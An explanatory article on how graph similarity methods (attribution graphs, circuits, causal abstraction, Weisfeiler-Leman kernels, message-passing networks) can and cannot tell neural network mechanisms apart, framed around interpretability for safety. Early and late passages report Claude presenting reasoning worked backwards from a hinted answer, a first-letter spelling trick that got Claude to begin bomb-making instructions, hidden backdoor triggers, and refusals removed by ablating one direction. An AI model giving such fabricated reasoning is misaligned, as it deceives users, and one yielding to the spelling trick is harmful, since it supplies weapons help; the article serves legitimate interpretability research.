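# What graph similarity methods can and cannot distinguish about neural mechanisms

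## Neural networks drawn as graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Graph similarity methods measure how alike two graphs are. Chemists use them to compare molecules. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now use them too, because a network's computation can be drawn as a graph. The way a network computes an output from an input is usually called its *mechanism*. These researchers hope that when two networks, or two runs of one network, produce the same output by different mechanisms, the graphs will differ.

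Much of the interest in mechanisms comes from safety. A model can have hidden conditional behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. It can also present reasoning worked backwards from a wanted answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's model Claude, given a hint on a hard sum, producing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. In both cases the text alone can look normal. A user can also bypass a refusal. Anthropic's researchers got Claude to begin bomb-making instructions by having it spell out "bomb" from the first letters of other words.

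### Neurons, weights and features

An artificial neuron is a formula that multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds the products and another number called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (often one that turns negative sums into zero). The result is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the network's input.

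Here is a network small enough to work out by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$$

On the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron has activation 1 and the second has activation 0, so the output is 2. On (1, 0), the first has activation 0 and the second has activation 1, so the output is 3.

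The *weight graph* of a neural network has a node for each input and neuron, labeled with any bias, and an edge for each weight, labeled with its value. It describes the model rather than a particular run, so the toy network has the same six edges whatever the input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that in a plain layered network like this one (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), the weight between two neurons in consecutive layers is the direct influence of one on the other. A neuron influences more distant layers through the layers in between.

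Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternate two kinds of layer. MLP layers process information at each token's position, and attention layers move it between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). An attention layer contains several *attention heads* working in parallel. For each position, a head scores the available positions and brings in information from them in proportion to the scores. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their inputs. Because the attention scores depend on the text, a transformer's weights alone do not determine how strongly one part of the network influences another on a given prompt.

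Neurons are also awkward units of explanation because a typical neuron in a language model activates for several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, therefore uses *features*. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a specific combination of many neurons, that occurs with a concept and changes the related behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress it.

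### Activation patching and circuits

To find out which parts of a network matter for an output, researchers interfere with them. In *activation patching* they run the network on one input, replace an internal activation with its value from another run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure the change in the output. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of components $S$ as

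$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ turns its output into a single number, and $\tilde h_S$ stands for the borrowed activations. Take the toy network on (1, 1) and borrow $h_1$ from the run on (1, 0). The activation falls from 1 to 0, the output falls from 2 to 0, and the effect is 2. Patch $h_2$ instead and the output rises from 2 to 5, an effect of −3, even though $h_2$ contributed nothing to the original output. So the score depends on which second run the researcher picks as well as on the network.

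Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. The model answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers suppressed its features for Texas and switched on features for California, found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The output changed to Sacramento. They chose the strength of the injected features themselves, so this is a looser intervention than copying activations across. Still, the changed output is good evidence that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin", which the original answer alone could not have established.

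The same method can be applied to a single connection. In *path patching*, researchers replace only the signal that one component passes to another. If they do this throughout the network and discard the connections whose replacement has little effect, the remaining connections form a *circuit*, a small part of the model's computation graph that suffices to reproduce one behaviour. Its nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or features, and an edge means that information flows from one node to another. Edge weights, where they exist, estimate the patching effect, commonly as an average over a set of prompts. Some methods record only whether an edge was kept.

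One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a small model predicts C. One attention head adds information about the previous token to each position. A second head, in a later layer, uses that information to find the token that followed B the first time and raises that token's score. Barez and colleagues report that these two kinds of head are enough to produce this behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs.

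A circuit in this sense describes the model only on the task that the prompts represent, though newer methods also extract circuits for a single prompt. A circuit also usually suffices only in part. According to Barez and colleagues, it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, so parts outside it could account for the remaining 20–40%.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and whole layers make coarse nodes, and it's often hard to say what any of them is doing. A *transcoder* is a sparse substitute for a network layer. Researchers train it to produce the same outputs as the layer from the same inputs, but by way of a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. In the simplest version training minimises

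$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{out}} - (W_{\text{out}}\, z + b_{\text{out}}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $h^{\text{out}}$ is the real layer's output and $z$ is the list of the transcoder's activations. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The surviving units often correspond to something a person can name, and they serve as the features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Dallas experiment has 30 million features.

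When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because they kept only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%.

An *attribution graph* shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on one particular prompt. To draw one, Ameisen and colleagues run the prompt through the original model, rewrite its MLP layers in terms of transcoder features, hold the attention patterns at their original values, and add a correction wherever the transcoder is off. The nodes are the features active at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections (error nodes) and the candidate output tokens. An edge stands for a direct effect of one node on another, and its weight is

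$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

the activation of the source times the strength of the connection on that prompt. The toy network shows how this differs from a weight graph, if its hidden neurons play the part of features. Only active features become nodes, so some edges drop out:

| Edge | Weight graph | Attribution graph for (1, 1) | Attribution graph for (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
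| $x_1 \to h_1$ | 1 | 1 | absent |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | 1 | 1 | absent |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | 1 | absent | 1 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | −1 | absent | 0 |
| $h_1 \to y$ | 2 | 2 | absent |
| $h_2 \to y$ | 3 | absent | 3 |

The two runs have no edge in common, although the network is the same. A difference between two attribution graphs can therefore come from the prompts, the models or both, so anyone comparing them has to hold one of these fixed. The graphs also leave some things out, including why attention moved information where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to add this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

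### Why anyone compares the graphs automatically

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune theirs to about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then works out what each feature responds to and groups similar features until a readable path such as Dallas → Texas → Austin emerges.

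That is slow. Anthropic describes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours for a full annotation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Producing the graphs, however, has become easy. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates them for popular open-weight models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper on that library, reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues used a language model for the grouping step, which cost 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 61 cents for a denser one. They annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia snippets this way, had another model pick ten for human review, and found two of the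 ten interesting.

Annotation of this kind makes single graphs readable, but the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of graphs. A set of 1,000 graphs has 499,500 pairs, which is too many to read even when annotation has grouped the features into supernodes. A method that summarizes each graph once and then compares the summaries needs only 1,000 passes over the graphs.

### Isomorphism and graph summaries

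The strictest comparison asks whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Such graphs are *isomorphic*. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, give the standard definition: graphs $X$ and $Y$ are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one matching $\pi$ of their nodes such that

$$uv \in E(X) \iff \pi(u)\pi(v) \in E(Y)$$

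Two graphs $X$ and $Y$ are isomorphic if their nodes can be matched one-to-one so that two nodes share an edge in $X$ exactly when their partners share one in $Y$. For a graph of a neural network, the matching must also preserve the directions and weights of the edges and any labels on the nodes. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the toy network, each together with its bias and its weights, produces a weight graph isomorphic to the original.

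No known isomorphism test runs in polynomial time on all graphs, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the number of nodes $n$. In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved a bound of $n^{O(\log n)}$, whose exponent grows slowly with $n$. For comparing networks, though, the bigger problem is probably that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer. If one weight in the toy network changes from 2 to 2.001, the two weight graphs are no longer isomorphic, although the outputs barely change.

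Researchers mostly compare graphs by comparing summaries of them. A *graph summary* is any fixed description computed from a graph, such as a histogram of edge weights, a list of statistics, a vector from a trained model, or the label counts from colour refinement, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. A similarity score measures how close two summaries are.

Any summary $S$ puts two graphs $G$ and $H$ in the same class when $S(G) = S(H)$. No method that uses only $S$ can distinguish graphs in the same class, because $f(S(G)) = f(S(H))$ for every function $f$, whether $f$ is a distance threshold or a classifier trained on any amount of data.

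Suppose the summary is the list of all weights and biases, sorted by size. Exchanging the two output weights of the toy network, so that $y = 3h_1 + 2h_2$, leaves this list unchanged. But the output changes from 2 to 3 on (1, 1) and from 3 to 2 on (1, 0). No method that uses only the sorted list can tell these two networks apart.

A finer summary that records each hidden neuron's bias with its outgoing weight can distinguish the two networks, because the neuron with bias −1 has outgoing weight 2 in one and 3 in the other. Adding detail makes the classes of graphs with the same summary smaller, and one could try to continue until each class holds a single graph, apart from differences in node names. A summary that achieved this while ignoring node names would be an isomorphism test, and no known isomorphism test is guaranteed to run in polynomial time on all graphs.

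## When two mechanisms count as the same

A researcher has to decide when two mechanisms count as the same before judging whether a graph method can distinguish them. There are at least four reasonable standards, and the toy network from the previous section is small enough to show where they differ. The network computes $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$, with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Suppose a researcher tests it on the four inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. The output is 3 on (1, 0), 2 on (1, 1) and 0 on the other two.

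**Same weights.** Two mechanisms count as the same if their networks have identical weights and biases, apart from the order of the neurons within a layer. The isomorphic toy network with $h_1$ and $h_2$ swapped meets this standard.

Two networks compute the **same function** if they give the same output on every input. For example, doubling the incoming weights and bias of $h_1$ doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weight then keeps its contribution to the output unchanged. The resulting network has different weights but computes the same function.

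Two networks have the **same tested outputs** if they agree on every input that somebody tried. Suppose we add a third neuron to the original network, $h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with an outgoing weight of 100. The neuron stays at zero on all four tests, so the outputs there don't change. On the untested input (2, 1), the original network outputs 7 and the enlarged one outputs 107.

**Same algorithm.** Two networks go through the same steps at some higher level of description. On the four tests, the original network in effect asks whether both inputs are on, which adds 2, and whether only the first is on, which adds 3. Compare it with

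$$y = 3\max(0,\ x_1) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

This network starts from 3 if the first input is on and subtracts 1 if both are on. It computes the same four outputs in a different way.

### Causal abstraction

Intuition about "steps" is a poor guide in a network with billions of weights. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a complicated network. The researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with a rule $\tau$ that translates activations into values of the variable. The algorithm must then predict what happens when somebody interferes with the network:

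$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the matching intervention, and Solve returns the final values of all the variables. The equation must hold for every intervention on an agreed list.

The usual choice is the *interchange intervention*, which applies activation patching to both the network and the algorithm. In the earlier patching example, borrowing $h_2$ from the run on (1, 0) raised the toy network's output on (1, 1) to 5. The same step in the algorithm sets "only the first is on" to yes and leaves "both are on" at yes, so the algorithm also outputs 2 + 3 = 5. The subtracting network can't output 5, because with hidden activations borrowed from the four tests, its only possible outputs are 0, 3, 2 and −1.

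Matching outputs is a weaker condition. The rule "2 if both are on, otherwise 3 if only the first is on" gets all four outputs of the original network right, but it wrongly predicts 2 after the patch, so it is false as an account of the mechanism.

| Change to the toy network | Same weights | Same function | Same tested outputs | Same algorithm on the tested inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
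| Swap the hidden neurons | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Double $h_1$, halve its outgoing weight | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Add the silent third neuron | no | no | yes | yes |
| Use the subtracting network instead | no | no | yes | no |

The standards can't be ranked from strict to loose. If the network could receive only 0s and 1s, the four tests would cover every input, and the subtracting network would compute the same function as the original but use a different algorithm.

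"Same algorithm" also means little without a stated level of description. Geiger and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as a limiting case, in which the high-level model has only an input and an output. At that level, the original and the subtracting network run the same algorithm. Large models rarely satisfy the equation exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on them as aiming for approximate causal abstraction, with relaxed criteria. Researchers commonly report the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree.

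### Merging and separating by mistake

A comparison can go wrong in two directions. It can merge mechanisms that differ, or separate mechanisms that are the same. The previous section's sorted list of weights and biases does both. It merges two toy networks with different functions, and it separates the toy network from the version with $h_1$ doubled, although those two compute the same function. (For a researcher who wants to know whether the weights are the same, that second result is correct.)

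Matching accuracy is too loose a test of whether two models use the same mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. All six models got between 98.9% and 99.8% right. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when patched in from another prompt, switch the model to that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two.

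Some of this apparent difference in mechanism comes from the cut-off. At 95% instead of 90%, the five sibling models no longer all give the same result, and some need three heads. One model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. A method that compares circuits as graphs would record a node being added and then removed, even though the underlying success rate may have changed very little.

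### Clock and Pizza

The best-studied dispute over whether two mechanisms are the same concerns modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn this perfectly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12 and concluded that the networks had learned two different algorithms.

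Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$ for some fixed step $w$. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. A network that represents angles by their cosines and sines has to multiply these coordinates to add the angles, because $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Attention can do this multiplication.

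The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, half the sum's angle of 30°. This takes only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks get around this by using several circles with different steps.

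For a single circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q^{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q^{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score gets smaller as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues based one measure, *distance irrelevance*, on this factor. It is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 in a model with constant attention, where the difference mostly determined the score, and 0.85 in a model with ordinary attention. Their other measure, *gradient symmetricity*, measures how similarly the score responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. It was 99.37% in the constant-attention model, as Pizza predicts, and 33.36%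 in the other. When they gradually increased attention from one setting to the other, they saw a transition from Pizza to Clock, possibly with hybrids in between.

Distance irrelevance uses only the output scores, so it can distinguish the two models without examining their internals. The models have the same function if "output" means the answer the network picks, but not if it means the full list of scores.

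In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that Clock and Pizza, which had been described as two algorithms, are two implementations of a looser version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder rules out most candidates and only 10 fits both. In the networks, the neurons tied to one circle give high scores to a cluster of candidates around the right answer. The neurons tied to another circle, with a different step, give high scores to a different cluster, and the right answer is the candidate that scores well on all the circles.

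The evidence for this is fairly broad. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (here 59), and observed this growth in trained networks of several designs. They also replaced neurons with simple fitted waves and found that accuracy held up over a wide range of training settings. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the waiting nodes in a linked list or a queue. On this view, Clock and Pizza could still differ as circuits.

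In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that lower-level difference too. They examined the signals entering the hidden neurons of a single circle in a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as adding the two vectors would produce. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

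Their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. They recomputed gradient symmetricity for many newly trained networks and measured how far apart the results were for each pair of designs. The gap between ordinary and constant attention was 0.77, which is smaller than the 1.24 and 1.35 separating these two from a plain network that receives the numbers side by side, but still large and highly significant. They also report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks carry the kind of term found in the Clock formula. Their mathematical argument against the Clock assumes that each first-layer neuron follows one simple wave pattern. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports single-frequency waves in all 512 hidden neurons of another network, but that network had no attention, so the finding doesn't bear on the disputed case.

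A pure Clock is probably the wrong description of these networks, and networks with ordinary attention still differ measurably from those with constant attention. If McCracken and colleagues are right about the algorithm, a graph method that separates the two kinds of network would correctly detect different circuits, but it would be wrong to conclude that they use different algorithms.

A graded answer may suit such cases better. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) proposed a way to score whether two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a variant's internal activations resemble its own parent's more than the other model's. If they don't, the models count as equivalent. To test the score on cases with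 known answers, they hand-built six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01.

### One network, many circuits

So far we have assumed that each network has one mechanism to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this by brute force in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. If so, the explanation is *identifiable*, a term from statistics for a quantity whose value the data can determine uniquely.

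Their networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of $k$ neurons each and one output per task, and they learned logic gates such as XOR (true when exactly one input is true). Networks this small allow a computer to list the candidate explanations. The researchers used two approaches common in the field. In the circuit-first approach, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each as logic gates consistent with their activations. In the algorithm-first approach, they wrote down ways to build XOR out of simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention.

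One XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms on it, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. The median number of circuit interpretations grew with network size, from 38 at $k = 2$ to 910,000 at $k = 5$, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these counts, at least up to four gates.

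That total is probably inflated, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that keeping only the sparsest candidates still left more than one.

If a behaviour has no single correct circuit, a circuit graph depends on both the network and the search that found it. Two searches of the same network can return different graphs, and a kernel that compares those graphs will distinguish them even though the network is the same. Researchers therefore need to know how much circuits vary within each network before they interpret a difference between two networks' circuits as a difference in mechanism.

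It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes exhaustive tests of small groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

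One reply, which Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets an engineer change it, a second explanation that does both equally well doesn't make the first less useful. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and predict the same motions.

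This reply works when the alternatives are interchangeable. The two formulations of mechanics make the same predictions about every experiment, whereas two circuits may behave alike only on the prompts used to find them. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) failed a direct test of whether one could replace another. If an engineer disables one such circuit to remove a behaviour, the behaviour may continue through the other.

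### Which standard a safety question needs

Some safety questions are easy to match to a standard of sameness. A regulator who wants to know whether the model in service is the one that evaluators examined needs the weights to be the same. If a company wants to know whether a routine update has made its model worse at ordinary work, agreement on tested inputs is enough, as long as the tests resemble that work.

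Answering questions about a model's reasons requires the algorithm standard. Claude's worked-backwards sum, described earlier, is one example, because honest calculation could have produced the same written steps. Refusals are another, because a model's refusal rate doesn't show how little the behaviour may depend on. He, Wu and colleagues took five models that refused 65–91% of harmful requests and removed one direction (a single pattern of activity across many neurons) from each model's residual stream. The models then refused at most 1.4%.

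Hidden conditional behaviour, such as a backdoor, requires the same-function standard, or at least agreement on every input that could contain a trigger. Agreement on tested inputs is too weak because whoever plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. If the trigger is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible triggers.

More testing of the same kind doesn't help. He, Wu and colleagues define a quantity $D^*$, the information that each trial provides, under the best available experiment, for separating the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. To be sure of establishing the claim with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, a researcher needs on average at least

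$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If the permitted experiments give identical results for both mechanisms, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials is enough. The toy network with the silent third neuron is in exactly this position. Someone restricted to the four tests could repeat them forever without learning whether the neuron is there.

Causal abstraction has the same problem if the interchange interventions take activations only from tested inputs. The third neuron is zero in all of those runs, so every patch leaves it at zero, and the enlarged network counts as an implementation of the harmless algorithm. A weight graph would show the extra neuron regardless of which inputs were tested. But it would also show a difference for the network with $h_1$ doubled, which is harmless. A researcher who finds that two weight graphs differ therefore still has to work out what effect the difference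 has.

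## The Weisfeiler-Lehman test and what it cannot tell apart

A comparison method must detect a difference between two graphs before anyone can interpret it. The best-known family of graph kernels and all standard message-passing networks have the same limits as a simple procedure called colour refinement. Mathematicians know exactly which pairs of graphs this procedure cannot tell apart.

### Colour refinement

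Colour refinement labels each node by what surrounds it. The labels go by the name of colours, though any distinct symbols would do. To compare two graphs, a program runs these steps on both at once:

1. Give each node a starting colour. If the nodes have labels, use those. If not, all nodes start with the same colour.
2. Describe each node by its own colour and the colours of its neighbours, keeping repeats and ignoring order.
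3. Replace each distinct description with a new colour, using the same code for both graphs.
4. Count the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic and the program stops. Otherwise it repeats from step 2 until a round no longer splits any colour.

Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, write the colour of node $v$ after round $t$ as

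$$c_t(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_{t-1}(v),\ \{\!\!\{\, c_{t-1}(u) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\}\Big)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, the double braces mark a collection that keeps repeats, and HASH assigns a different colour to each different description. The procedure needs at most as many rounds as the graph has nodes. Each round takes time proportional to the number of edges, so even an attribution graph with tens of thousands of edges is cheap to process.

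Different colour counts prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. Equal counts prove nothing, and graphs whose counts agree in every round are *WL-indistinguishable*. The initials stand for Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, who published the idea in 1968. Many computer scientists spell the second name "Lehman", but "Leman" is the plainer transliteration from Russian, and both spellings refer to the same test. The original algorithm coloured pairs of nodes, as *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018) points out, and colour refinement is the simpler one-dimensional version, or 1-WL. (Strictly, 1-WL also takes non-neighbours into account, but machine learning researchers treat the two as the same.)

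The standard example of failure is a ring of six nodes compared with two separate triangles. All the nodes start with the same colour. Each of the twelve nodes has two neighbours of that colour, so they all receive the same new colour, and this repeats in every round. The test stops without finding a difference, even though only the ring is connected.

*Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2011) explains that a node's colour after $t$ rounds corresponds to the tree made by listing its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on for $t$ steps. Three steps in one direction around a triangle lead back to the starting node, whereas in the ring they lead to the opposite side. The tree does not show this difference because it treats a node reached a second time as a new node.

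### The WL kernel

A yes-or-no test isn't much use for ranking graphs by similarity. Shervashidze and colleagues turned the colours into a score. Let $\phi_t(G)$ be the list of colour counts of graph $G$ after round $t$. The WL kernel multiplies the two graphs' counts of each colour and adds up the products over all colours and over rounds 0 to $T$:

$$k(G,H) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big\langle \phi_t(G),\, \phi_t(H) \big\rangle = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \sum_{c} \phi_t(G)_c\; \phi_t(H)_c$$

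Larger graphs get larger scores, so researchers usually normalise:

$$\bar{k}(G,H) = \frac{k(G,H)}{\sqrt{k(G,G)\; k(H,H)}}$$

The normalised score lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the graphs' colour counts are in the same proportions, even if the totals differ (as with one triangle and two triangles), and 0 if the graphs share no colours.

Take a path of four nodes and a star with one centre and three leaves. Both have four nodes and three edges.

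| Round | Colour | Path | Star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any node | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | one neighbour | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | two neighbours | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | three neighbours | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | end node beside a two-neighbour node | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | two-neighbour node beside an end and another two-neighbour node | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | end node beside a three-neighbour node | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | three-neighbour node beside three ends | 0 | 1 |

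Round 0 contributes 4 × 4 = 16, round 1 contributes 2 × 3 = 6, and round 2 contributes nothing, for a total of 22. The path compared with itself scores 16 + 8 + 8 = 32, and the star compared with itself scores 16 + 10 + 10 = 36, so the normalised score is $22/\sqrt{32 \times 36} \approx 0.65$.

That score depends heavily on $T$, the number of rounds. For this pair it is 1.00 with no rounds, 0.88 with one, 0.65 with two and 0.51 with three, and it keeps falling because further rounds add only to the denominator. A WL score therefore means little unless the researcher also states $T$. The ring and the two triangles, by contrast, score exactly 1 for every $T$.

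Shervashidze and colleagues defined the kernel more generally. In each round, a researcher can apply any kernel for labelled graphs to the newly coloured graphs and add up the results. One kernel they chose counts shortest paths of equal length between nodes of matching colours. This version separates the ring from the triangles. The ring has six pairs of nodes at distance 1, six at distance 2 and three at distance 3, while the triangles have only six at distance 1, so the normalised score is 36/54, or about 0.67. This version takes more computation because the program has to find the shortest paths.

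The basic kernel also counts only exact matches. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) note in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that the test can't represent two subtrees as similar, only as equal or different. If two nodes each have a hundred neighbours and differ in one, the test gives them unrelated new colours, and the mismatch spreads to their neighbours in the next round.

This is a serious problem for graphs of neural networks, because their edges have real-valued weights and two separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal weights. If the colours include the exact weights, the networks share no colours after the first round, however similar they are. Rounding or dropping the weights makes matches possible again, but the test can then fail to distinguish different graphs, as it does with the ring and the triangles.

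### Message-passing networks

A message-passing network replaces the colours with vectors and learns how to update them. It is itself a neural network, which here takes a graph of another neural network as its input. In the basic version that Morris and colleagues analysed, each layer computes

$$f_t(v) = \sigma\Big( f_{t-1}(v)\, W_1 + \sum_{u \in N(v)} f_{t-1}(u)\, W_2 \Big)$$

where $f_t(v)$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $t$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices set by training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After the last layer, a *readout* such as a sum combines the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph. A researcher can train the network to put graphs into classes or compare the vectors of two graphs directly.

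Xu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues proved in October 2018 that learned vectors can't pick up differences between nodes that colour refinement misses. The proof is by induction. At the start, nodes with the same label get the same vector. Suppose that after $t-1$ rounds, any two nodes with the same colour also have the same vector. If two nodes have the same colour after round $t$, they had the same colour one round earlier, and their neighbours had the same collection of colours. The two nodes therefore had equal vectors, and their neighbours had the same collection of vectors. The layer applies the same formula to these equal inputs, so the new vectors are equal too.

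If two graphs are WL-indistinguishable, they have the same collection of node vectors after every layer, and any readout that ignores node order gives the same result for both. The proof holds for any $W_1$ and $W_2$, so no amount of training data lets the network tell the graphs apart. It also covers more elaborate update formulas, as long as each node receives only its own vector and the unordered collection of its neighbours' vectors.

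In the other direction, a network matches the test if it never merges two different descriptions. Xu and colleagues stated this as a condition on the update, on the way of combining neighbours, and on the readout: each must give different outputs for different inputs. Their Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) can meet the condition with a sum followed by a small multi-layer network:

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big( \big(1+\epsilon^{(t)}\big)\, h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)} \Big)$$

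Here $\epsilon^{(t)}$ is a fixed or learned number that keeps the node's own vector distinct from its neighbours'.

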